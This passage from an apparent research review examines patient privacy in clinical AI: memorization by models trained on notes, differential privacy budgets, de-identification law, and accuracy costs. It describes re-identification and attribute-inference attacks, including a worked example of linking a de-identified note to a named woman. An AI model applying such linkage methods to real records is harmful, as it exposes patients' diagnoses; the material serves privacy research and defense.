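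The measurements have some smaller problems. The HIV groups differed more in sex ratio than those for any other condition, so the gap of 0.32 is less certain. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5, to judge whether an output disclosed a diagnosis, but it often counted a symptom as a diagnosis. They reviewed all 1,084 disclosures that rested only on symptoms and reversed 82%, so the published results are more reliable than GPT-5's initial judgments. They also did not give the model they tested the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. That training might have suppressed the copying or made the model easier to question.

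These points reduce the numbers, but they do not explain why patients in the training data were more exposed than similar patients outside it. The study is good evidence that a large model trained on identifiable notes can reveal information about patients to someone who knows very little about them, but weak evidence of how often a carefully trained hospital model would do so.

### Why copied notes matter

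Copying passages from one note to the next, known as copy-forward, can put a sentence about a patient's overdose in 12 notes. A model trained on those notes for three epochs will process the sentence 36 times, and each time training adjusts the parameters to make it more probable. Of the passages that Ronaghi and colleagues found to be both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

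Deleting exact duplicates would miss most copied passages, because doctors usually edit the text they copy, changing "three weeks ago" to "two months ago" or adding a new dose. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and that standard deduplication tools leave such passages in place. At that rate, ten slightly edited copies of a sentence could have the effect of eight identical ones.

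Copying also weakens a privacy budget that protects single notes. Removing one of the 12 notes leaves the overdose recorded in the other 11, so the model could learn of the overdose even if the budget guarantees that it would be almost the same without that one note.

### Does a privacy budget stop it?

Differential privacy reduces membership leakage. When Jagannatha and colleagues retrained their models with DP-SGD, most leaked less than 1%. Part of the improvement came from gradient clipping alone. With almost no noise, and so no useful privacy guarantee, GPT-2 leaked about 2%, compared with 7% under ordinary training.

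Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*. They fine-tuned three models on 1,304 clinical notes in which realistic substitutes had replaced the patients' identifiers. For each note, software picked out up to 100 key phrases and removed any identifiers it recognized among them, and the model wrote a synthetic note from the rest. They then counted the synthetic notes that contained an identifier from the corresponding original. The table gives averages over three runs.

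| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

For Llama-3.1, the strictest budget made almost no difference. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with differential privacy does not automatically provide a privacy guarantee, and that the synthetic notes would not meet the HIPAA standard for de-identified data. They are right about HIPAA, but their broader conclusion does not follow from the experiment. As with Maria Lopez's name, differential privacy limits only how much more often an identifier appears when a given note is in the training data than when it is not.

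The researchers could not test that limit because they did not measure how often an identifier appears when the model has not been trained on the note. Under the guarantee, at ε = 1 and their δ of 1/1,304, the 27 affected notes can be at most e times the number expected with each note left out of training in turn, plus one. So if the software worked correctly, identifiers from at least 10 of the 27 notes would have appeared anyway.

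One of their examples shows how this happens. The original note said a patient worked at Alaska Air. A key phrase about his work included the word "Alaska", and the model wrote that he worked at Alaska Airlines. Anyone could have guessed that without seeing the note. Ages, dates and cities also count as identifiers, and a model will sometimes produce the right one by chance.

The key phrases also create a leak that the budget does not cover. The guarantee applies to the fine-tuned model and would extend to any text the model wrote from public instructions. Here the instructions came from the private notes, with no noise added, so the synthetic notes as a whole had no differential privacy guarantee at any ε. When the researchers left identifiers in the phrases, the number of affected notes for Llama-3.1 at ε = 1 rose from 27 to 293, which shows how much the model copied from its instructions.

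A separate weakness is that the budget protected single notes, but the collection follows patients over time, so a patient may have several. Jagannatha and colleagues give the standard rule for k related records, under which ε becomes kε and δ becomes k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. For a patient with five notes in Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, the stated ε rises from 1 to 5. The allowance for failure, δ, rises from less than 0.1% to about 21%, which leaves the patient with almost no guarantee.

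Sarkar and colleagues partly accept this analysis. They write that the guarantee still holds for whole records and that they measured only whether single identifiers reappeared. They suspect that many of these words came from the models' original training. They also cite two tests in which differential privacy prevented copying. In one, on customer reviews, a model trained at ε = 4 reproduced none of the private phrases that researchers had planted in its data, while a model trained without differential privacy reproduced four out of five. In the other, Google's VaultGemma, trained with differential privacy from the start, showed no detectable memorization when given the first 50 tokens of a training document.

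GPT-2's drop from 49 affected notes to 15 with differential privacy is also less encouraging than it looks, because the model included only about 5% of the requested key phrases in its notes, compared with 24% without differential privacy. Including fewer of these phrases gave it fewer chances to reveal anything from patients' records.

The experiment is best read as a warning about how hospitals use differential privacy, not as evidence that the mathematics failed. A hospital that wants to publish synthetic notes must also check them for names, and must either keep private text out of the instructions or count its use against the privacy budget.

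No study has yet tested whether a privacy budget would prevent the kind of disclosure that Ronaghi and colleagues found. In theory a small budget would, if it covered everything one patient contributed. Suppose a model that has not read the notes of patients with HIV attributes the condition to 1% of them. With a budget of ε = 1 per patient, reading the notes could raise this to at most 2.7%, plus δ, whereas the model in the study attributed HIV to about a third of the patients who had it. If ε = 1 applied to each note instead, it would guarantee nothing for a patient with 14 notes, because the probability could rise by a factor of e^14, or more than a million.

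### What would settle it

The missing experiment would train one large model several times on the same notes. One version would use ordinary training and stop when its predictions on new patients were best. Another would use the notes with identifiers removed, and others would use differential privacy at several values of ε per patient. Ronaghi and colleagues trained for three epochs in 282 hours of graphics processor time, so a university could train half a dozen versions, although training with differential privacy takes longer.

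Researchers should choose at random which patients to leave out of training, which would avoid the imbalance in the HIV groups. They should also test patients with and without sensitive diagnoses in their natural proportions. To show that a model falsely attributes HIV to fewer than one in a thousand patients without it, they would need to test about 3,000 such patients and find no errors.

Researchers could adapt Stibbe and colleagues' random labels to text by giving each patient an invented detail, such as one of two fictitious clinic codes, that nothing else in the record could predict. They would place the detail in one note for some patients and copy it through every note for others, which would measure the effect of copy-forward directly. Running the test on a deliberately overtrained model would confirm that it works.

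If stopping training early and removing identifiers brought disclosures down to the level for patients the model had never seen, a privacy budget would add little protection against this kind of attack. Hospitals would have a strong reason to adopt a per-patient budget if the model still disclosed more about some patients in its training data and only the versions trained with such a budget protected them, provided the model could still perform its task.

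## Does removing identifiers make a budget unnecessary?

The most successful attack on the family-practice model relied on names and dates that its developers could have removed before training. Many hospitals already remove identifiers before they share records. If that protects patients well enough, hospitals have little reason to accept the noise and bookkeeping of a privacy budget.

Removing identifiers also has practical advantages. A hospital cleans its notes once, and any number of developers can then train on them without using up a privacy budget. Cleaning also gives patients some protection if someone steals the notes from a developer's computer. Training with differential privacy doesn't protect stolen notes, because it limits only what the finished model reveals.

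### Two routes in US law

HIPAA lets a hospital de-identify records in either of two ways. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, street addresses, telephone and record numbers, all parts of dates except the year, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. It may keep diagnoses, test results, sex, ages below 90 and, for most areas, the first three digits of the ZIP code.

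Under Expert Determination, a person with statistical training examines the data and certifies that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is very small. The expert can let researchers keep dates that Safe Harbor would remove, which helps them study how an illness develops over weeks. HIPAA sets no number for "very small", so two experts can reach different conclusions about the same data.

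After either process, HIPAA no longer restricts the sharing or sale of the records. In *Explaining de-identification*, Rijo (2026) calls the purpose of de-identification "legal rather than technical".

Removing identifiers has also become cheap. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) tests a free toolkit that runs on one workstation, so the notes never leave the hospital. The toolkit combines fixed patterns for dates and numbers, a model trained on clinical notes and a general language model, and replaces whatever at least one of them flags. It found 98.9% of the identifiers in a set of intensive care nursing notes. The language model took about 0.4 seconds per note, so it would need about 11 hours for 100,000 notes of that length.

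### The German evidence that it works

The best evidence for de-identification comes from Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*. They tested 15 identifier detectors on 400 German cardiology discharge letters and on court judgments, news and e-mails. They recommend combining 13 of the detectors and replacing anything that at least one of them flags with a realistic substitute, such as a different surname. A secret key determines the substitutes, so the same name always gets the same replacement, and nobody can recover the original without the key. This method is called pseudonymization.

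The letters mentioned people 2,800 times, and the 13 detectors missed one mention. The researchers then attacked the cleaned text. In one attack they tried to match the most frequent substitutes with the most common real surnames, using a public list of name frequencies, but they identified nobody in any of the collections. Another attack compared the words around a name in one document with the words around names in others. On the original e-mails it picked the right person out of 3,697 candidates 72% of the time. After replacement it succeeded 0.9% of the time, or 3.9% if the attacker could first train on labeled examples.

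Most of the remaining risk came from names that the software missed. When the researchers replaced only what at least two detectors had flagged, the number of names left in the e-mails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the second attack succeeded about five times as often. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Maier (2026) writes that with enough detectors the pseudonymization of clinical text "has become very safe", and advises hospitals to focus on finding more identifiers.

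However, combined detectors also remove ordinary text. The 13 detectors replaced about 13% of the non-identifier words in the letters. With all 15 detectors, a program that extracts medications from the letters scored 0.346 instead of 0.371. The loss is small, but extraction was already poor.

The results for the letters are weaker than they look. The published letters contain no real names, so the team inserted invented ones, and real letters may contain nicknames and misspellings that are harder to find. The attack that compared surrounding words recovered almost nothing from the cleaned letters, but it had succeeded only 2.7% of the time on the uncleaned ones. More than half of the patients appear in only one letter, so the attacker has nothing to compare for them. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that this result reflects the makeup of the collection more than the effect of removing identifiers.

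The researchers also left every date in the text, and dates made up 85% of the identifying words. Even counting only the types of identifier they did replace, 9.5% of letters still contained at least one. None of their attacks tried to match a patient's medical history with a named record from elsewhere, although the risk of such matching is the main objection to de-identification.

### Finding a person without a name

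Suppose a hospital publishes a de-identified note about a 47-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes who has twins. The note includes the first three digits of her ZIP code, which cover an area with 400,000 residents. The table uses invented but plausible proportions to show how quickly these facts narrow the search for her.

| Fact in the note | Share of remaining people who fit | People expected to fit |
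|---|---|---|
| Lives in the area | | 400,000 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 200,000 |
| Aged 47 | 1 in 80 | 2,500 |
| Mother of twins | 1 in 50 | 50 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 1 in 200 | 0.25 |

If the facts in the note are independent of each other, there is about a 78% chance that no other resident fits all of them. The attacker then finds a local newspaper story about a 47-year-old mother of twins who is running a marathon for diabetes research. He can attach her name to the note, which also describes her treatment for an eating disorder. The note contains none of the identifiers that Safe Harbor lists by name.

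Since the 1990s, researchers have matched de-identified records to named people. Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's records this way, and estimated that sex, date of birth and ZIP code together single out 87% of Americans. A later test used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records in Washington State hospital discharge data.

Diagnoses alone can be enough to identify a patient. Loukides, Denny and Malin showed in 2010 that more than nine in ten patients in a research sample had a combination of diagnosis codes that no other patient of the hospital shared. A billing clerk who could see those codes next to names could have found the same patients in the research data. In 2017, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague showed that a few publicly known facts, such as the years in which a woman gave birth, could single out people in medical claims published by the Australian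 government, which covered about a tenth of the population. The government had already taken the files offline, but it could not recall the copies that people had downloaded.

These cases show that linkage works, but they are poor evidence of how often it would succeed against notes cleaned to the current US standard. The governor's record included his full date of birth and ZIP code. Safe Harbor removes both, partly because of Sweeney's work. The Australian and Washington data did not follow Safe Harbor either.

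### The attack on New York notes

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, after removing identifiers with Philter, a standard US de-identification tool. They argue that a note's medical content and seemingly harmless details still connect it to the patient's identity. Their invented example is a pregnant patient who loves dressage. Even if the tool has removed her date of birth and ZIP code, a reader can infer that she is an adult woman and probably lives in a wealthy area.

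The researchers fine-tuned BERT to predict six facts from each de-identified note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the local income was above the median, and the year and month of the note. The model predicted sex with more than 99.7% accuracy and did better than chance on all six, even when trained on only 1,000 notes.

They then measured how well the model could predict a patient's borough from different amounts of information. An AUC of 50 on their scale is no better than guessing.

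| Information given to the model | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 58.6 |
| De-identified note | 78.4 |
| Identified note | 82.8 |

Removing the identifiers lowered the AUC by only 4.4 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that the law treats as safe. Their figures support this for boroughs, but Philter may have missed some identifiers. The name of a Brooklyn clinic left in a note, for example, would directly reveal the borough.

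Knowing a patient's borough is also far from enough to identify her. To estimate how often an attacker could identify the right patient, the researchers used the language model's predictions to filter a database of patients and assumed that the attacker picked one of the remaining people at random. For example, if the group included the right patient 17% of the time and had 50 members, the attacker would succeed 0.34% of the time, which was the highest rate among the many settings they tried. An attacker who always guessed the most common value for each fact would succeed at most 0.0091% of the time, so the model made the attack about 37 times as effective. The 0.34% is an expected rate calculated from group sizes, not a count of patients actually identified.

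### The attacker's list of patients

The calculation assumes that the attacker has a database of every patient. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a partial list would make the attack harder, but how much harder depends on what is missing from it.

If an attacker's list is missing some people at random, the average success rate hardly changes. When the list covers only half of the patients, the right one will be on it half as often, but each group of matching people will also be half as large, so a random pick is twice as likely to be right if she is there. The loss falls on small groups, because an attacker who narrows the list to one person can no longer be sure he has found her, as he could with a complete list.

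The facts missing from a voter roll matter much more. A roll gives sex and address, from which an attacker could work out the borough and local income, but it does not show who visited a hospital in a particular month or how they paid. Sex, six areas and two levels of income divide people into only 24 groups. Even if the model predicted all three facts perfectly and the roll listed only the 170,283 patients in the study, an attacker who picked a name at random from the matching group would be right at most 0.014% of the time (24 in 170,283). A real roll also lists millions of people who were never patients there, which would lower the rate further.

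The attack is therefore realistic mainly for someone who already has a list of patients and visits, such as an insurer, a hospital employee or a thief with stolen billing data. Some of them can already see the diagnoses and would gain little, but a thief whose file contains only appointments and insurance details would gain much more.

The group sizes also undermine one of the paper's larger estimates. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to 278 million urban Americans and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 people. But their six facts can form at most 5,760 groups. In a population that large, the groups would average about 48,000 people each, so the rate would be far lower. Their estimate of about 170 patients for a collection the size of MIMIC-IV is more reasonable if the attacker has a list of that hospital's patients.

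In other ways the study probably understates the risk. The attacker used six broad facts and ignored the patient's illness, job and family, all of which helped to identify the mother of twins. He also chose at random within the group. The researchers point out that an AI agent could do much better by reading each note and searching the web and social media for matching people. A hospital can't treat 0.34% as either an upper or a lower limit on its risk, because the figure comes from one model, one hospital and one unusually well-informed attacker.

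### Identifiers missing from the answer key

Developers test de-identification software against notes in which people have marked the identifiers. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues found in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) that these markings can be wrong too. Three annotators marked 5,322 identifiers in 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, and the researchers compared eight large language models with two specialized programs.

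The best language model found 96.0% of the identifiers with a simple prompt based on the HIPAA list. Stanford's TiDE program found 75.9%, although the researchers ran it without the list of each patient's known details that it normally uses. Of the 211 identifiers that the best model missed, 61 were specific to the hospital, such as the abbreviation "TCH" or the name of a building. Describing four such categories in the prompt reduced those misses to 13.

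The models also removed 414 items that the key did not count as identifiers. An expert reviewed 49 of these and found that all were real identifiers. The researchers then corrected the key for the ten notes with the largest disagreements, which raised the number of identifiers in them from 1,531 to 1,758, so at least 13% had been missing. The share across all 100 notes would be smaller because these ten were the worst cases, but a program can still score 99% against the key and leave in identifiers that nobody marked.

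A hospital abbreviation can help identify a patient, because few children in a city have a particular rare cancer, and fewer still received treatment for it in a given building. Palacios and colleagues argue that HIPAA's catch-all already covers such details. They also note that each hospital has its own abbreviations, so a prompt written for one will not work unchanged at another. Burkin cites a similar problem with trained programs, one of which found only 39% of the names in the nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%.

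Even an accurate score can mislead readers about how many patients remain exposed. In Burkin's test on discharge summaries, the toolkit found 95.3% of the identifiers. The summaries averaged about 59 identifiers each, so it missed nearly three per summary.

### Attacks that need no names

Better detection of identifiers would not help against a membership attack, because the attacker already has the patient's record. The employer with the applicant's old X-ray can succeed even if no name ever entered the training data. Knolle and colleagues' audit included emergency department records that the Boston hospital had already de-identified, and it still found a small group of highly exposed patients in them. Attribute inference does not need names either, since an attacker can describe a neighbor by her age and operations.

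The risk varies by model. Stibbe and colleagues trained on de-identified records from the same hospital and found almost no difference between patients in the training data and other patients. For a model of coded events with few parameters per patient, removing identifiers and testing the result may be enough. Nobody has shown this for a large language model trained on de-identified notes, which would still contain the stories that make patients easy to recognize.

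### Europe's test of anonymity

Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove a list of identifiers. European law treats records as anonymous only if no one could identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used", and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous records. Records in which codes have replaced names are still personal data if someone could identify a person by such means.

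Two fines in 2026 show how strictly regulators apply the test to medical histories. Both went to subsidiaries of IQVIA, a company that sells analyses of health data. The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) summarizes the Italian regulator's decision of September 23. IQVIA said its Italian database, which covered about a million patients of 800 general practitioners, was anonymous. The regulator disagreed because each patient had a permanent code that linked years of diagnoses, prescriptions and tests to a year of birth, sex and location.

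IQVIA had commissioned two assessments that rated the risk as low. According to *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026), one relied on k-anonymity, which checks whether each person shares a chosen set of quasi-identifiers with enough others. The regulator objected that this check covers only some attributes, so the rest can still single a person out. The regulator tested whether someone could isolate one patient, link her record to other data or infer something new about her, and held that the ability to re-identify people was enough, whatever the company intended. The database also contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, because doctors had typed them into free-text fields that the extraction software did not clean.

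The regulator gave IQVIA 120 days to comply with the GDPR if it wants to continue. Alternatively, the doctors must anonymize the records before the company receives them. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal.

France fined another IQVIA subsidiary €5 million in May, mainly for breaking the terms on which the regulator had authorized two databases covering tens of millions of people. This company also argued that its data were anonymous. According to CNIL's *Health data* (2026), the regulator rejected that argument because each patient had a unique code, the records were detailed, and they could be combined with public information.

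The reasoning in both cases would cast doubt on whether many research collections are anonymous. MIMIC-IV also links each patient's detailed history to a permanent random number, although only approved researchers may use the data. A hospital that wants to count each patient's privacy loss against a budget needs a similar code, which makes its records harder to call anonymous.

The EDPB applies the same test to a model's parameters. According to its 2024 opinion, personal data may remain "absorbed" in them even when the developer never intended the model to reveal it, and a model designed to answer questions about specific people in its training data can never count as anonymous. The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, so a hospital whose training notes were truly anonymous would not need to prove anything about the model. After the IQVIA decisions, however, few collections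 of full patient histories seem likely to qualify as anonymous. A hospital that removes only identifiers will usually still need evidence about the model itself, from an audit or a privacy budget.

The law is still changing. The Italian regulator accepts that, after the EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in a case known as SRB, coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot re-identify anyone. It refused to apply this to IQVIA, which had designed the whole system for collecting the records. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until October 30, follows a similar approach. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that the same data could be anonymous for one organization and personal for another. A hospital that keeps the original records could still identify its patients, so removing names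 from a copy would not free the hospital from the GDPR.

The EU is also revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. In October 2026, the member states agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the law has not changed.

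### Evidence that would decide it

Researchers have yet to try a linkage attack on a large language model trained on notes that a hospital has stripped of identifiers as thoroughly as current software allows. The hospital would use several detectors, set them up with its own abbreviations and building names, and have a second team correct the answer key used to score them. It would then train the model on the notes of randomly chosen patients and leave out the rest.

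Attackers in a re-identification test should receive only information that real attackers could obtain. One group might have a voter roll, another news reports and social media, and another a stolen list of appointments. They would name the patients they thought they had identified and say what they had learned from the model, and the hospital would check each answer privately. The hospital should report how many patients the attackers identified correctly and how many they misidentified, since the share of identifiers removed measures neither.

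A test of 3,000 patients could be enough. At the 0.34% rate from the New York study, attackers would identify about 10 of them, against fewer than one at the baseline rate. The hospital should also run a membership attack on every patient, because a linkage test alone would miss the risk from an employer who has a patient's X-ray.

If the attackers learned no more about patients in the training data than about other patients, removing identifiers would be enough for that model and that kind of attacker. If they still learned more even with the best identifier detectors, better cleaning could not prevent it without deleting the medical content, and the hospital would have to limit each patient's influence on training or restrict who can use the model.

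## What a privacy budget costs in accuracy

A model trained with differential privacy is usually less accurate than the same model trained without it. The loss can be negligible, or so large that the model does no better than guessing. The size of the loss depends on how many patients' records the hospital has, how hard the task is and what the model had learned before it was trained on the records. A less accurate model can harm future patients if it misses their disease.

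### Why rare conditions suffer

In the readmission model example, each of the 50,000 discharge letters enters about 100 batches with its gradient clipped to a length of 1, so its total contribution in any one direction is at most about 100. The noise in that direction partly cancels over the 10,000 steps, so its total is typically 400 (4 times the square root of 10,000).

| Patients who share a trait | Largest total push | Typical total noise | Ratio |
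|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 400 | 2,500 |

The noise hides a single patient, as it should, but it also nearly hides ten patients with the same rare disease, which doctors might want the model to recognize. In practice, the ten letters would not all push the model in the same direction, so their ratio would be below 2.5.

Clipping makes this worse because it mostly reduces the influence of letters about unusual patients. Once a model has learned the common patterns, letters about typical patients produce gradients too small to be clipped.

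More data helps because the noise does not grow with the number of patients. If ten hospitals pooled 500,000 letters and kept the same sampling rate, noise and number of steps, each letter would have the same ε. About 100 patients would have the rare disease, and the ratio would rise to 25. Larger batches also help because, up to a point, the noise needed for a given ε grows more slowly than the batch. Pretraining on public data helps because the model already recognizes edges, organs or words and needs to learn less from the protected records.

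### The warfarin trial

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) described the early attack that revealed patients' genetic markers, and also measured the risk to patients of preventing it. The researchers trained models on 2,644 patients to predict the dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from genes, age, height and other facts. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke, and too much can cause bleeding.

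They then simulated a 90-day clinical trial. One group of patients started on the standard 10 milligrams a day, another on a dose chosen by an ordinary model, and a third on a dose chosen by a differentially private model. After the first days, the researchers used standard rules to adjust every patient's dose according to simulated clotting tests. They calculated the risks of stroke, bleeding and death from the test results.

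At ε = 5 or below, the private models raised these risks to as much as 1.26 times their level under the fixed dose, which uses no genetic data. No budget both clearly benefited patients and stopped the attack on the main gene, because the benefit required ε of 20 or more and stopping the attack required ε of 1 or less.

The trial is weaker evidence about modern models, because the training set was small and the researchers used private versions of linear regression and histograms, not DP-SGD. The non-private model raised an attacker's accuracy at guessing the gene from 36% to 58%, but the attack was only about four percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. Most of the gain came from the real link between genes and dose, which holds for everyone, so much of what the attack revealed was outside the scope of differential privacy. A strict budget blocked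 the attack largely by stopping the model from learning that link, which the model also needed to be useful.

### The first tests on hospital data

*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) tested DP-SGD on 21,877 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. The AUC of the best model for predicting death fell from 0.82 to 0.60 at ε = 3.54. For predicting a stay of more than three days, which is much more common than death, it fell from 0.69 to 0.60. The AUC of a model for identifying 14 findings in chest X-rays fell from 0.84 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

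These results gave differential privacy a bad reputation in medicine, but the X-ray model's poor performance probably came more from clipping or poorly suited training settings than from the noise that strong privacy requires. Its score had already fallen to 0.51 at ε ≈ 174,000, where the program adds little noise and the privacy guarantee is meaningless. Later teams did far better on the same X-rays.

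### Medical images

Ziller and colleagues trained models on three image collections of very different sizes. The first two rows of the table use a correlation score, on which guessing scores 0% and a perfect classifier 100%. The liver rows show how much the region the model outlined overlaps with the true one.

| Task | Images | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε of a billion or more | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
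| Classify radiology scans | 1.3 million | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| Flag skin lesions that need prompt treatment | 10,015 | 15.6% | 37.5% | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| Outline the liver | 131 | 42.8% | 74.7% | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Outline liver tumors | 131 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 29.7% | 28.4% |

With 1.3 million scans, a budget of ε = 1 lowered the score by about a tenth. With 131 scans, the same budget made the tumor model useless, though that model was already poor without it. Many hospital projects have datasets closer in size to the second. Ziller and colleagues note that most of the medical AI products approved in the United States were trained on fewer than 1,000 samples.

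They trained every model from random parameters because they consider it unacceptable to pretrain on other patients' scans without protecting those patients. Ziller, Kaissis and Rueckert nevertheless used such pretraining in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, a 2024 study led by Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh. The team pretrained a small network on 210,652 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a research collection from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. They then trained it with DP-SGD on 153,502 X-rays from a hospital in Aachen, Germany.

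The AUC was 0.897 without differential privacy, 0.874 at ε = 7.89 and 0.831 at ε = 0.29. Given one patient with a finding and one without, the model would wrongly score the second higher about 10, 13 and 17 times in 100, respectively. The losses were even smaller on CT scans for pancreatic cancer, although the team had only 975 training scans and no pretrained network. The AUC was 0.997 without differential privacy, 0.993 at ε = 8 and 0.956 at ε ≈ 1. This was an easy task, since the model trained without differential privacy was almost perfect and more than half of the patients had cancer. A small dataset therefore doesn't always prevent accurate private training, but it makes it difficult for a task as hard as outlining tumors.

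In *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet (labeled everyday photographs), with DINOv3 (a method that learns from unlabeled images), or on MIMIC-CXR with labels for the same five findings. They trained each network further on five X-ray collections. The table gives the AUC at ε below 1.

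| Collection | Training images | ImageNet start | DINOv3 start | MIMIC-CXR start | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 15,000 | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.894 | 0.928 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 86,524 | 0.610 | 0.631 | 0.744 | 0.777 |
| PadChest | 88,480 | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.839 | 0.895 |
| CheXpert | 128,355 | 0.680 | 0.692 | 0.771 | 0.823 |
| UKA-CXR | 153,537 | 0.741 | 0.791 | 0.844 | 0.888 |

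On ChestX-ray14, Suriyakumar and colleagues' private model did no better than guessing. A private model pretrained on MIMIC-CXR scored within 0.033 of a non-private model on the same collection, though it had to detect only five findings. The text of the paper reporting that result puts the remaining loss on the three largest collections at 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points, but its table shows 3.5 to 5.6 across the budgets tested.

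The pretraining data mattered more than the budget. On VinDr-CXR, raising ε from below 1 to between 3 and 10 improved the model pretrained on ImageNet by about 0.05, while pretraining on MIMIC-CXR instead improved it by 0.18. The budget does not cover the MIMIC-CXR patients, so the best results came from using their records without the same protection. Hospitals can defend this when those records are already widely available to researchers, but many diseases have no such collection.

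Adding images from the same source seems to help much more than pooling images from hospitals with different equipment and labels. On PadChest, ten times as many images raised the AUC from 0.646 to 0.756 at ε below 1 when training started from DINOv3, twice the gain under ordinary training. Pooling all five collections (471,896 images) did not help even the models that started from MIMIC-CXR. At the strictest budget, pooling lowered the AUC on UKA-CXR from 0.844 to 0.820, although it did no harm without differential privacy.

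Most of these figures probably understate the accuracy lost to differential privacy. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their ε values leave out the privacy lost while choosing training settings, and Ziller and colleagues also tuned their models on the data. Many of the budgets protect single images, and protecting each patient at the same ε would reduce accuracy further.

### Which patients lose accuracy

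Evidence is mixed on whether patients in small groups lose the most accuracy, as they should if noise hides those groups. In the Aachen X-rays, the loss across eight findings had almost no correlation with the number of cases (0.06). Findings that were already hard to detect tended to lose more. At ε = 7.89, the AUC fell by 0.038 for congestion but only 0.016 for fluid around the right lung. With eight findings, the correlation behind this pattern (0.44) could easily arise by chance. Even the rarest finding appeared in 6.5% of the test images, so the study could not show what happens to a disease that affects one patient in 5,000.

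Patients under 30 were the smallest age group, with fewer than 3% of the training images, but at ε = 0.29 their AUC fell by 0.052, less than the 0.069 drop for patients over 80. The researchers suggest that young people's X-rays are easier to read because young patients cooperate better and have fewer other illnesses.

In the 2026 study, gaps between men and women mostly stayed small, while gaps between age groups depended on the model's starting point. On PadChest, the ordinary model's sensitivity differed by 0.1 percentage points between age groups. With differential privacy, the difference reached 19.5 points from the DINOv3 start but stayed below 1 from the MIMIC-CXR start. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that differential privacy amplifies existing gaps in sensitivity and does not create new ones, which is hard to reconcile with the increase from 0.1 to 19.5 points on PadChest.

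Suriyakumar and colleagues found no significant widening of the gaps between groups, probably because their private models performed poorly for every group. But when they estimated how much each training record helped with later predictions, they found that strict budgets made Black patients' records much less useful for predictions about other Black patients.

In their review of medical studies, Mohammadi and colleagues found that models for well-structured imaging tasks can stay accurate even under strict privacy budgets, but that models for complex or underrepresented kinds of data often lose a lot of accuracy. They also found that the losses differ between groups of patients, though most of the studies did not check for this. A model with a small average loss may still be much less accurate for some groups, so a hospital should measure accuracy for each group before adopting a private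 model.

### Clinical text

Accuracy losses are larger for text. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) compares ways to train a model that reads a discharge summary and assigns diagnosis codes. The study used 44,778 summaries from MIMIC-III and only the 50 most common codes. All the final models had 1 billion parameters and started from the same public language model.

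The direct method fine-tunes the small model on the summaries with DP-SGD. A second method trains a larger model privately, has it write synthetic summaries and trains the small model on those. The third, distillation, uses two larger models, each trained with half the privacy budget. One writes synthetic summaries, and the other scores how likely each code is for each summary. The small model learns to reproduce these scores, which carry more information than yes-or-no labels. Because it trains only on synthetic summaries and their scores, the larger models' privacy guarantee also covers it.

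The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true codes the model finds with the share of its codes that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and the model scored 0.521 without differential privacy.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Synthetic summaries only | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |
| Distillation | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |

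The best private model recovered 63% of the ordinary model's score at ε = 6 and 55% at ε = 4. At ε = 2, direct fine-tuning did best and recovered half, because distillation had to split a small budget between two models. Training on synthetic summaries alone hardly improved results as the budget grew. At ε = 6, the distilled model made about 11 wrong decisions per summary across the 50 codes, compared with 5 for the ordinary model, which is too many for hospital billing.

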